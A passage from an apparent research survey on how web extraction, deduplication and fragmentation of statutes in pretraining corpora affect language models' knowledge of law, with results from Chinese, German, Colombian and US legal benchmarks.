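| 1 | 0.95 | over 99.9% | 0.87 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 94% | 0.76 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 61% | 0.66 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 11% | 0.49 | under 1% |

A small amendment therefore tends to leave only one version in the corpus, so the model's knowledge depends on which copy the program keeps. A larger amendment tends to leave both versions, and the model's knowledge then depends on how many copies of each there are and when they appear in training.

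In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) collected 355 dated versions of parts of five UK Acts. Part 1 of Schedule 4 to the Localism Act 2011 is a real example of the first case. Its versions of November 2012 and May 2022 are each about 105 kilobytes long and differ in 4 of 351 lines. A Welsh Act had removed paragraph 38(2), so the later version has a row of dots in its place and a note explaining the removal. Even if the four lines had nothing in common, the similarity would be about 0.98. A program that kept the 2012 version would leave a repealed paragraph in the corpus and delete the only sign of its repeal.

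Such small differences were rare in that collection. Stuhlmann and colleagues compared 259 pairs of consecutive versions. The median pair differed in 21.4% of its lines, and only 14 pairs differed in less than 1%. One reason is that the researchers kept at most four versions of each part, so neighbouring versions were often years apart, with many amendments between them. Consecutive versions would differ less if the collection included every version Parliament made.

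The 21.4% figure doesn't show whether a deduplication program would keep both versions in the median pair. Lines in Schedule 4 average about 50 words, and a line counts as changed even if only one word differs. If lines elsewhere are of similar length and each changed line had one new word, the similarity would be about 0.96 and the program would drop a version. If the changed lines were completely rewritten, the similarity would be about 0.65 and the program would nearly always keep both.

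### Which copy survives

A program that finds matching documents needs a rule for which one to keep. Okazaki and colleagues kept the most recently crawled page. Their corpus came from 21 crawls between 2020 and 2023, and the rule removed more than 80% of the pages collected around 2020. For RedPajama-V2, Weber and colleagues also favoured recent crawls. They went through 84 crawls from newest to oldest and marked a document as a duplicate if its exact text had already appeared. Because these copies were identical, the order could not change which wording survived. For near-duplicates, they published the MinHash signatures so that users could apply their own rules.

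The latest-crawl rule in *Olmo 3* had limited reach because the pipeline compared near-duplicates only within each of 32 portions of the corpus. If the developers assigned documents to portions at random, two versions of a section had only a 1-in-32 chance of being compared. A statute with hundreds of near-identical copies could keep 32 of them, each the latest crawl in its portion. *FineWeb*'s builders deduplicated each crawl separately, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026). They found that this did better than several rules that kept one copy of each repeated line across all the crawls. With this method, an old version can survive once for every crawl that contains it.

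The effect of the choice is easiest to see in software, where every version of a file has a date. Source files, like amended statutes, usually change a few lines at a time. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, ran a widely used deduplication script on the full histories of 306 randomly chosen code repositories and a smaller set of mature ones. The script keeps the first version it reads from each group of similar files. When Chopra supplied the versions in an order unrelated to their dates, the current version survived for only 40% to 52% of files. Sorting them from newest to oldest raised this to 94% with almost no extra computation. Chopra did not train models on the results, so the study does not show what a model would learn from them.

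A web crawl lacks the dates that made Chopra's fix simple, since the crawl date is not the date of the law. The problem affects official sites as well as neglected copy sites. The UK's official site, legislation.gov.uk, publishes earlier versions of Acts at their own addresses, so the most recently crawled copy of Schedule 4 could be the 2012 version. A site may also show an amendment before it takes effect, so the newest text may not be the current law.

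A rule for legal text would need to use the date each version came into force. Stuhlmann and colleagues had this date for every version in their collection because the official site supplies it. But dropping all the old versions would cause a different problem, because a court deciding a dispute over events in 2015 normally needs the law of 2015. Ideally, a corpus keeps both the old and current versions with their dates attached.

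### Models that have learned both versions

Even when a model has been trained on the new version, it may still give the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new head of government or chief executive. The models gave the earlier holder a higher probability in 53% to 54% of all cases, but in many of these they may not have known the newer name. The researchers therefore looked only at changes where the model could produce the newer name when the question included a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of these, the model preferred the older name when the question had no date. Adding a line with the date restored the newer answer in 61% to 81% of those conflicts.

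One explanation is that the older fact appears more often in a model's training data. Hossain and colleagues tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. But it fits the Wikipedia results, where models matched the versions with the most copies.

A legal change in Vietnam produced much larger effects. On 1 July 2025, new legislation reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on which province old addresses now belong to. At least 20 models had learned about the reform, in the sense that they answered at least half the questions correctly when the question mentioned it. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a month and year later than the reform to the question raised that share to as much as 100%.

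The questions named the old province, which might have prompted the old answer, so Phan and Nguyen also tried 80 addresses without the old province's name. They put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Ten of the 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. The researchers did not examine the models' training data, so they could not tell whether the old map was more common there. But for these models, a wrong answer to an undated question often did not mean that the new law was missing.

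## Three experiments on turning web pages into text

Extraction can damage the text inside a document before any filter or deduplication program reads it. To measure the effect, researchers ran different extraction software on the same crawled pages and trained a separate model on each result. The choice of software made little difference to scores on general tests but a large difference to scores on questions about tables. Two teams used MMLU, a broad knowledge test with some law questions, but reported only overall scores. None of the experiments measured legal knowledge separately, although statutes depend on layout more than most web text does.

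### What an extractor does

A crawler saves a page as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. The code for one section of a statute usually also includes the site's menu, a search box, links to neighbouring sections, a cookie notice, scripts, and text that stays hidden until the reader clicks on something. Tags label each element as a paragraph, list item, table cell and so on, but they don't reliably show which elements are the main content. Many sites use tables just to line up ordinary text.

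An extractor has to pick out the main content and then write it as plain text, choosing what to put between one table cell or list item and the next. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of resiliparse, a popular extractor, failing at both steps. On a news page, it kept a list of trending headlines and lost the article. On a page from a software manual, it kept the sentence that introduces a list and dropped the list. On a page about an aircraft, it ran table cells together, so the year of the first flight (2002), the number built (225), the number in service (225), the crew (2) and the passengers (8 to 12) became "200222522528 - 12".

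No extractor can recover text that the crawler never received. Of the 2,008 pages in the *WCXB* benchmark (Foley, 2026), 23 had no main content in their code because a script loads it after the page opens. An online legal code that works this way would enter a corpus as empty pages.

Most large corpora rely on rule-based extractors. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three that builders of public corpora have used. jusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its share of links and how many common words such as "the" and "of" it contains. This removes menus, but usually tables too, because a cell containing a number doesn't resemble a sentence. Trafilatura is designed to keep lists and tables as well as sentences, and can fall back on other tools, including jusText. Resiliparse applies simple rules to tags and text patterns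 and is built for speed.

Model-based extractors replace such rules with a small language model. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MinerU-HTML, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It divides a page into blocks, keeping each list or table whole where it can. It then makes a stripped-down copy, about 13% of the original length, and the model labels every block in the copy "main" or "other". Software restricts the model's output to those two labels and collects the "main" blocks from the fuller version of the page, so the model can omit text but cannot invent any.

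Running even a small model on all of Common Crawl's 300 billion pages would cost too much. Ma and colleagues therefore grouped pages that share a template, ran the model on one page per group, and turned its decisions into rules for the others. The model read only 0.4% of the pages. A state's online code probably forms one or a few such groups, so one bad decision, such as discarding the line that gives a section's effective date, could affect thousands of sections.

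Model-based tools don't always extract text better than other tools. Foley scored 13 extractors from 0 to 1 on how closely their output matched the correct text. MinerU-HTML, which is model-based, and trafilatura scored almost the same on articles, at 0.93 and 0.92. MinerU-HTML did much better on forums, scoring 0.79 to trafilatura's 0.58. But trafilatura did better on technical documentation, 0.89 to 0.84, and those pages have long texts and side menus like an online legal code. The score depends only on which words appear, not on their order or layout, so a statute that had lost all its indentation could still score 1.

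### Questions about tables

Li and colleagues extracted text from the raw pages behind an existing corpus with resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, then filtered and deduplicated each output the same way. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the results scored 42.6, 41.9 and 41.2 respectively on a set of general tests. Scores from repeat runs with smaller models varied by about as much, so these differences mean little.

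The corpora behind those similar scores were very different. Some 61% of the surviving pages passed the filters with only one of the three extractors, because the filters work on the extracted text, and the tools had extracted different text from the same page. For 7.6% of websites with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor accounted for at least 80% of the site's surviving pages. A developer's choice of extractor may therefore decide whether a small legal site gets into the corpus.

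The team then collected pages with substantial data tables, using a classifier whose training examples of useful tables came partly from Wikipedia and .gov sites. They trained each model on a mix of 20% table pages, all processed by one extractor, and 80% general web text. They tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, which consists of questions about supplied tables.

| Extractor for the table pages | Correct answers |
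|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 11.9% |
| Trafilatura | 3.7% |
| jusText | 1.6% |
| No table pages, twice as much training text | 1.1% |

Resiliparse led trafilatura by 8.2 points and jusText by 10.3. The jusText result is easy to explain, since jusText had removed most of the tables. The trafilatura result is more surprising, because when Ma and colleagues compared extracted tables with the originals on a scale from 0 to 1, trafilatura scored 0.34 and resiliparse only 0.02. Their measure gives higher scores to a neat grid of rows and columns, whereas resiliparse just separates cells with spaces. In one sample Li and colleagues examined, though, trafilatura kept the grid and lost what was in the cells. Losing the figures may harm a model more than losing the grid, but Li and colleagues could not rule out that other differences between the extracted pages explained the gap.

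This is the clearest evidence that extraction can change what a model is able to do, but the team did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs to check for chance variation. The test was also open-book, so it measured whether a model could read a table, not whether it remembered one. A model trained on well-extracted tables might be better at reading a pasted tax table without knowing any more tax rates.

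Computer code is a closer parallel to statutes, because its indentation can carry meaning. Trafilatura tends to strip the indentation from code and join its lines, but this did no clear harm. In both of the team's trials, models trained on code pages extracted with trafilatura wrote correct Python, a language where indentation changes what a program does, slightly more often than models trained on resiliparse's versions. A quarter of the training text in these trials was ordinary source code with its layout intact, which probably taught the models the layout that the web pages had lost. A web corpus that lacks a legal collection, as Olmo 3's does, has no comparable supply of clean statutes.

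### One gain reported twice

Ma and colleagues tested MinerU-HTML against trafilatura, changing only the extractor. They ran both on the same two Common Crawl archives and applied identical filters and deduplication to the outputs. A model trained on about 62 billion tokens from the MinerU-HTML version averaged 50.82% on 13 general tests, compared with 49.74% for one trained on the trafilatura version.

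*Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gain of 1.08 points from a model-based extractor, almost certainly from the same experiment. Both papers come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and Dripper's public code is MinerU-HTML. They describe the same cleaning steps and the same 13 tests. They also report the same two averages to the second decimal place, and the same scores for both models on knowledge, reasoning and reading. The papers give different model sizes, 1.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, but this is probably rounding. The two reports should count as one result.

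The size of that result is uncertain too. Ma and colleagues measured both models 15 times during training, and the final gap was the third largest. The average gap was about 0.7 points, and in one late measurement trafilatura was ahead by 0.04. Most of the final gap came from general knowledge, where it was 1.93 points, compared with 0.49 for reasoning and 0.35 for reading comprehension. The general knowledge group includes MMLU, but that test covers dozens of subjects, so the gain doesn't show whether the model knew more law.

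Yu and colleagues ran a separate experiment with four extractors, including Dripper, on 18 million pages. They cleaned each extractor's output with the same rules, trained models on it, and scored the models from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect). The best and worst extractors were 0.019 apart for models with 400 million parameters and 0.003 apart for models with 1.4 billion. Retraining the smaller model from different random starting points typically changed its score by about 0.004, so the gap between the larger models could easily be chance. In a smaller comparison in *FLUX* (2026), trafilatura scored 0.433 and resiliparse scored 0.409, although trafilatura produced about a third fewer English tokens.

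Removing clutter matters far more than the choice of tool. When Yu and colleagues switched off the extraction step in their own system, leaving menus and footers on every page, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's score fell by 17%.

That system uses one small model to extract and clean pages. Unlike ordinary extractors, it also rewrites some poor pages that it would otherwise delete. The rewritten pages scored an average of 0.89 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how similar their meaning was to the originals. That score would probably barely change if "shall" became "may", which can remove a legal duty. Rewriting may help a model learn general facts from a messy page, but it is a poor way to prepare the text of a statute.

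### A flattened provision

Lost indentation, which can seem to narrow the firearms ban in section 922(g), can also change who gets overtime pay. The Fair Labor Standards Act entitles most employees to it. Section 213(a)(17) of Title 29 exempts some computer workers, and the Office of the Law Revision Counsel lays it out as follows (job descriptions shortened):

```
(17) any employee who is a computer systems analyst, computer
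programmer, software engineer, or other similarly skilled worker,
whose primary duty is—
    (A) the application of systems analysis techniques ...;
    (B) the design, development, ... or modification of computer
        systems or programs ...;
    (C) the design, ... or modification of computer programs
        related to machine operating systems; or
    (D) a combination of duties described in subparagraphs (A),
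        (B), and (C) the performance of which requires the same
        level of skills, and
who, in the case of an employee who is compensated on an hourly
basis, is compensated at a rate of not less than $27.63 an hour.
```

Without line breaks and indentation, the end of the paragraph reads:

```
... or (D) a combination of duties described in subparagraphs (A),
(B), and (C) the performance of which requires the same level of
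skills, and who, in the case of an employee who is compensated on
an hourly basis, is compensated at a rate of not less than $27.63
an hour.
```

Suppose a programmer designs software, the duty in (B), for $20 an hour. In the official layout, the last two lines return to the margin, so the pay condition covers all four duties. The programmer earns too little for this exemption and keeps the right to overtime. In the flattened text, the condition seems to belong only to (D), so the programmer seems exempt. A careful reader could notice that "who" must refer to the employee, not to a duty. A model might learn to use that clue, or learn the rule from the many pages that explain it.

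Other extraction errors change the meaning in other ways.

| Error | What remains | What the paragraph seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| All lines run together | Every word | The pay condition applies only to (D) |
| The list disappears | The opening and closing words | Any computer worker paid at least $27.63 an hour is exempt, whatever the duties |
| Lines without a final full stop disappear, as in C4 | The closing words | There is a pay rate but no rule |

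Retrieval systems can cause a similar loss when they cut documents into pieces of fixed length. *LabourCrew* (2026) warns that these cuts routinely separate a rule from the proviso, or condition, that limits it.

A better extractor would not necessarily preserve the layout. The House's website indents a paragraph by attaching a style name to it, and plain text has no place for style names. MinerU-HTML keeps these names while its model sorts the blocks, but its usual output format records headings, lists and tables, not paragraph indentation. It could keep every word of section 213(a)(17) and still lose the layout. By contrast, *Bundesrecht* (2026), a dataset of German federal law, has a separate field for words that follow a list, and the House's XML files also label them.

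Courts can disagree about what a provision's layout implies. In *United States v. Hayes* (2009), the Supreme Court interpreted a definition of domestic violence crimes in which the phrase "committed by", followed by a list of family relationships, appeared inside the second of two clauses. The majority held that the phrase described the whole offence, not just the element in that clause, but conceded that a semicolon or line break would have made this clearer. Two justices dissented. Extracting text from a web page can remove the layout that such arguments depend on.

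Numbering doesn't fully make up for lost indentation. *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code* (2025) describes software that uses both to work out the levels of the Code. The software still sometimes confuses the "(i)" that follows subsection (h) with the "(i)" that is the Roman numeral for one.

Tables can lose even more. Section 1 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes income tax "in accordance with the following table", so an extractor that drops tables removes the tax rates. Fused cells are harder to notice. In the 2024 federal Sentencing Guidelines, the row for offense level 20 begins with ranges of 33–41, 37–46 and 41–51 months for defendants with increasingly serious criminal records. With the cells run together, it begins "2033–4137–4641–51". A reader who knows the table can separate the numbers, but a model with only the fused version has little basis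 for doing so.

### Finding text by subsection number

Lawyers cite provisions by number, and the number has to be exact. *CLaw* (2025), which describes a corpus of Chinese statutes, notes that judicial opinions often have to cite the exact subparagraph. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether models could find a subsection when the prompt contained its full text. One task supplied sections of the US Code, with their numbering, and asked for the exact words of one subsection or smaller unit, a task a paralegal should get right nearly all the time.

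With prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo succeeded 84% of the time, GPT-4o 91% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, which contained more sections, the success rates fell to 38%, 48% and 57%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest models in the published results, date from 2024 and may have seen the test questions in training. Models have improved so much since then that the scores are mainly of historical interest.

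The prompts included the subsection numbering, so flattened text in the prompt did not cause these errors. The test also left out the 5,946 sections that contain tables. Training on 9,900 examples of these and similar tasks raised the score of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5-turbo from 52% to 100% on the US Code task with short prompts. Some of a model's trouble with subsection numbers may therefore come from too little practice in using them, which cleaner pretraining text alone might not fix.

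In another task, Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed a number or a word such as "shall" in the statutory subsection they supplied, then asked the models for its text. In 1,000 prompts, GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording 44 times and GPT-4o 10 times. In those answers, the models apparently reproduced the version they had learned in training instead of the one in the prompt.

The same three researchers had already tried the closed-book version of the task in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). They gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, only a title and section number of the US Code and asked for the text. It never reproduced a section exactly. Sometimes it got the gist right but dropped some words and invented others, and often it gave the gist of a different section.

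## Reciting statutes in Chinese and German tests

GPT-3 could not reproduce any section of the US Code, but that test covered only one old model. Larger tests now cover newer models and the laws of China and Germany. In these closed-book tests, the tester names a provision and the model has to write it out. General legal understanding helps little with reciting a provision, so this is the most direct check on whether a model has learned a text.

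### Article numbers and paragraph numbers

The *CLaw* benchmark, by researchers at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi, has by far the largest test set. The researchers downloaded 453 texts from China's official database of laws and removed regulations and other documents that are not statutes, which left 306 national statutes in 424 dated versions. A Chinese statute consists of numbered articles. An article may have several unnumbered paragraphs, and a paragraph may contain a list of numbered items. The researchers split every text down to the level of items and obtained 64,849 entries.

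The paper tests ten models from early 2025 on two tasks. One gives the law, its date and a provision's number, and asks for the wording. The other gives the wording and asks for the number. The main results come from the second task, so they measure whether a model can locate a text, not whether it can recite one. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro did best, naming the right article 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 reached about 56%, and no model from outside China scored higher than the 24.1% of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max.

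An answer counted as right at paragraph level only if it gave both the right article and the right paragraph. Averaged over the models, paragraph accuracy was about a third of article accuracy. Item accuracy was almost the same as paragraph accuracy.

The missing paragraph numbers could explain this pattern. A reader finds the third paragraph of an article by counting line breaks, so an extractor that joins the lines removes the only sign of where it begins. Article and item numbers are part of the text, so they remain. Some of DeepSeek-R1's errors in the wording task fit this explanation, because the model reproduced the words of the law but misplaced the paragraph boundaries. When asked for the second paragraph of Article 25 of the Administrative Litigation Law, it wrote out the second and third, and when asked for the third, it gave the fourth.

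Damaged layout is probably not the only cause. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that models often returned the wrong subsection even when the prompt contained the numbered text. The scoring may also have lowered the figures, because the corpus leaves the paragraph field empty for an article with only one paragraph, so the answer "paragraph 1" may have counted as an error.

### Scoring a recitation

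Scoring the wording task requires a measure of how closely two texts match. The usual one is ROUGE-L, which rests on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the official text has *m* words, the model's answer has *n*, and the longest shared sequence has *L*, then

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

A rule in Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure translates as "The unsuccessful party shall bear the costs of the proceedings", which is ten words. The answer "The losing party shall bear the costs" has seven words, six of which appear in the same order in the rule, so it scores 12/17, or 0.71. The answer "The unsuccessful party shall not bear the costs of the proceedings" scores 20/21, or 0.95, although it reverses the rule. The score can therefore be low for a correct paraphrase and high for a serious mistake.

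Doubao-1.5-Pro had the best score on the wording task in *CLaw*, a ROUGE-L of 0.555. *CLaw* also reports that the model's answers needed an average of 47.8 single-character corrections, and interprets this as about one error in eleven characters. If errors were that rare, the ROUGE-L score would be well above 0.8, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. The ROUGE-L score seems more reliable.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.018 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, while Doubao scored 0.451. The gap was smaller on BERTScore, which compares meaning: GPT-4o scored 0.592 and Doubao 0.808. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o could paraphrase the gist of the law without its exact words. However, BERTScore may give wrong answers scores too high to support that conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found that all 15 models it tested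 had BERTScores between 0.70 and 0.72, although some were right far more often than others.

The errors of DeepSeek-R1 are more informative than the averages. The researchers give examples of several types, though not how common each was:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Text from a neighbouring provision | All of Article 62 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, then the requested Article 63 |
| Text from elsewhere in the same law | Article 45 of the Advertising Law, followed by fines from Article 64 |
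| A small change of wording | "Specific measures" for "procedures, time limits" in the Patent Law |
| Invented text | A rule about foreigners stranded by equipment failure, instead of one on permanent residents |
| Refusal | A claim that "relevant regulations" prevent the model from quoting a public statute |

The model also gave text from the wrong version of a law. Its answer on the Road Traffic Safety Law suggests that it learned the statute as one continuous text, in which Article 63 always follows Article 62.

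Lan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark*, applied the same kind of test to a single field. They collected 3,165 provisions from China's Labor Law and related instruments. The Labor Law has only 107 articles, so most provisions come from less prominent texts. The prompt gives the name of the law and an article number, tells the model to answer as an expert, and forbids paraphrase and explanation. The benchmark scores the answers with ROUGE-L. A model that Lan and colleagues trained on labour law did better than general models and other legal models in every category of task. This fits the view that exposure to the text matters, although a model can also improve by practising the test format.

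### Much-cited German provisions

The newest results come from *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 models on 200 German provisions. Half are the provisions cited most often in sample answers to 81 law exam cases, and half are those German courts cite most often. The prompt names the statute and section and asks for the exact current wording, or for the most detailed summary possible if the model can't reproduce it. The table shows average ROUGE-L scores, multiplied by 100.

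| Model | Provisions cited in exam answers | Provisions cited by courts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Mistral Large | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| Median of all 32 models | 20.6 | 17.1 |

A score near 10 probably means no recall, since any two German provisions share some common words in the same order. The median model scored not far above that, even though these are among the best-known provisions in German law. Claude Opus 5's score of 90 shows that a strong model can reproduce much-cited provisions almost word for word. Zubaer and colleagues ran Opus 5 through an agent program, but the transcripts show that the model had access only to the prompt.

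Even so, the test covers the easiest part of the law. It includes 200 of the 106,354 provisions in German federal law, or about 0.2%. The scores are weak evidence of how well the models know a regulation that courts rarely mention.

Models that recited well also tended to write better answers to the exam cases. The rank correlation between essay scores and recitation of the provisions from the exam answers was 0.92, or 0.75 after the team allowed for the models' general ability. In *CLaw*, accuracy in finding provisions also correlated with ratings of legal reasoning, at 0.61 for articles and 0.70 for paragraphs. Neither result proves that knowing the wording improves the reasoning, as Zubaer and colleagues caution, because the same training could improve both.

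### Exact facts in Colombian law

The Colombian benchmark points to a similar weakness, though it doesn't test recitation. Manrique and colleagues asked 15 models without internet access 1,042 questions checked by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model averaged more than 0.45 out of 1 for correctness on questions that required a written answer.

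Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for one exact fact. Three asked which judge wrote a particular ruling, and four asked which article of Law 2220 of 2022, on conciliation, contains a given rule. Like the number task in *CLaw*, these four give a provision's content and ask for its number. One of the rulings dates from 2025, probably too late to be in many of the models' training data. The conciliation law is old enough to be in most models' training data, but it replaced a law from 2001, so the web had two decades of pages that connect the same subjects with other article numbers.

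The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to check 5,140 numbered laws and other legal sources that the models had cited. Of these citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% referred to a real source that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% referred to a source that doesn't exist. The models had mostly learned which laws exist, but often not what each one contains. A legal team checked a sample by hand and agreed with 91% of GPT-5.4's flags for wrong or invented citations.

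### How fragments could cause these errors

The errors a model makes should depend on how its training text was fragmented. Many legal sites put each section on its own page, without the definitions and exceptions that appear elsewhere in the statute. For example, section 922(g) bans certain classes of people in the US from having firearms. Section 921 defines the domestic violence misdemeanors that the ban covers, and section 925 exempts firearms for government use, except for people convicted of those misdemeanors. A model trained only on the page for section 922 could recite it perfectly in a test and still wrongly state that a police officer under a restraining order may not carry a service weapon.

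Because quotations are fragments, they can also blur the boundaries between provisions. The fourth paragraph of Article 20 of China's 2008 Patent Law denies patents to inventions that applicants have filed abroad in violation of the first paragraph. When *CLaw* tested DeepSeek-R1 on the fourth paragraph, the model put part of the first in front of it. The fourth paragraph makes little sense alone, so commentators probably quote the two together, and the model may have learned them as one passage.

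Training can split a complete document into pieces, because developers usually train on sequences of fixed length, often several thousand tokens. China's Civil Code has 1,260 articles and more than 100,000 characters. At about one token per character, sequences of 8,000 tokens would divide it into about 13 pieces. If the page gives the law's name only at the top, only the first piece would contain it. A model could then learn the wording of Article 900 without learning which law it belongs to. It might continue the article correctly from its opening words but fail when given only the law and the number. Losing the law's name in this way would tend to produce answers that mix different laws. The examples from DeepSeek-R1 mostly mix provisions of the same law, which is some evidence against this explanation, at least for that model.

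Amending acts, such as the 1996 one that raised the threshold for diversity jurisdiction, are another kind of fragment. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) explains that Germany publishes its federal statutes and regulations in an official gazette as amending laws. A justice ministry website provides almost all federal law in consolidated form, but only in the current version. For example, the first instruction in the German Federal Government's *Draft Act on the Development and Testing of an Online Procedure* (2025), an amending text, inserts a new Book 12, beginning with section 1121, into the table of contents of the Code of Civil Procedure "after the reference to Article 1120". A model trained on this text could learn the heading of section 1121, but nothing about what section 1120 provides.

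Amendments can also renumber paragraphs. If an act inserts a new third paragraph, the old third paragraph becomes the fourth, while the article keeps its number. A model trained on text from before and after the change would then see two different versions of the third paragraph. This could contribute to the large gap between article and paragraph accuracy in the Chinese test.

### Working out the current text from amendments

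A model that has learned an old statute and the act that amended it could in principle state the current text, but experiments suggest that combining the two is difficult. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

The original experiment is in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the Technical University of Munich, paired amendments with the laws they changed, collecting 908 pairs from 140 gazette documents across four major German codes. The models' versions were 93% to 99% similar to the correct text, but the exact-match results were less impressive. An answer can be 99% similar and still have the wrong deadline, so the team recommends treating the output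 as a draft that a person must check.

The lower figure for chains is about what we would expect if errors accumulate. A model with an independent 50% chance of getting each amendment right would get a chain of two right 25% of the time and a chain of three 12.5% of the time. The reported 21% lies between those two figures.

These models were given the old law and the amendment and told to combine them. In pretraining, the two texts may be millions of documents apart, with nothing linking them, so the same models would probably do worse at consolidation from memory. Newer models may well do better at both tasks, but this still suggests that an amending act is a poor substitute for the consolidated text in a training corpus.

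Programs that apply amendments as explicit operations have done much of this work well. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) describes a tool that automated 93% of the operations people had done by hand. One operation replaces the second "and" in a numbered item with "or", a small edit that can change who is covered. Some of the remaining cases were ambiguous even to human readers. The 93% is not comparable with the German figures, because a single provision can require several operations and one failure makes the whole text wrong. Etcheverry (2025), in *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation*, instead trained a small language model to write the amended text and reported a success rate of over 63% on a difficult French bill.

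Models can also put an edit in the wrong place. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) tests models on converting bills into structured files and marking the words that each bill would strike or insert. The main score counts only exact matches, but a model can earn credit for the right words in the wrong place. When the researchers also required the preceding words to match, average scores fell by 0.08 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

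### Other explanations

Fragments are one of several possible explanations. Another is that there are too many provisions to learn. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Germany's 106,354 federal provisions would come to about 21 million tokens at 200 tokens each, a tiny part of a corpus like Olmo 3's 6 trillion. The number of copies of each provision is a more plausible limit, because repetition strongly affected memorization in the Hubble experiments. Too few copies could explain why models do badly on obscure laws, but not why accuracy falls from articles to paragraphs, since every page that prints an article in full also prints all its paragraphs.

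A lack of discussion explains that fall better. Lawyers and judges link a provision's number to its content when they write about it, and they rarely mention minor paragraphs. Discussion seems to help models less with exact wording. The German test used only provisions that examiners or courts cite often, yet most models recited them badly. Of the 32 models, 21 scored higher on the provisions from the exam answers than on those that courts cite most. Courts often cite procedural rules, such as those on costs, by number alone, so the number appears on many pages without the text. The exam set also includes many articles of Germany's constitution, which people quote far more often than procedural rules.

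Refusals lower some scores without showing that a model lacks the text. OpenAI's o1, the weakest model at finding article numbers in *CLaw*, often declined to answer. DeepSeek-R1 once refused to quote a law of April 2024 because its knowledge ended in July 2024, even though that cutoff is later than the law. A model that avoids long quotations would also do badly on the German test, because the prompt allows summaries but they score low on ROUGE-L. The paragraph gap also appeared in the number task, where refusals to quote matter less because the prompt already contains the wording and the model only has to identify it.

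Of the other possible causes of these errors, outdated versions of a law are the hardest to distinguish from fragmented text, because a renumbered article can look like a recall error. In a side experiment, *CLaw* gave DeepSeek-R1 a search tool and asked for Article 82 of the Securities Law as it stood in August 2014. The correct text is one sentence forbidding the use of misappropriated public funds to trade securities. The model gave a long rule on company takeovers, which had been Article 82 in 1998 and became Article 89 in 2005. It had found the text on a page dated 1998, noticed the date, and concluded from two other pages that the article had not changed.

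## Case citations and state rules in the United States

American law allows a wider test of whether discussion helps a model learn the law. Thousands of later opinions cite some Supreme Court decisions while hardly any cite others, and the fifty states often answer the same legal question differently. If models know best what people write about most, they should do well on landmark cases and on rules that most states share, and badly on obscure cases and rare rules. Much of the evidence fits this pattern, with important exceptions, but it is hard to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its quality.

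### Famous and obscure federal cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Large Legal Fictions*. They sampled 5,000 cases each from the federal district courts (which hold trials), the federal courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They then tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 on 14 types of closed-book question.

| Difficulty | What the questions asked for |
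|---|---|
| Low | Whether the case exists, which court decided it, its citation, who wrote the opinion |
| Moderate | Whether the court affirmed or reversed, a quotation, a case that the opinion cites, the year a later decision overruled it |
| High | Whether it agrees with another case, its facts, how it reached the court, what happened afterwards, the legal question, the holding (the rule that the case stands for) |

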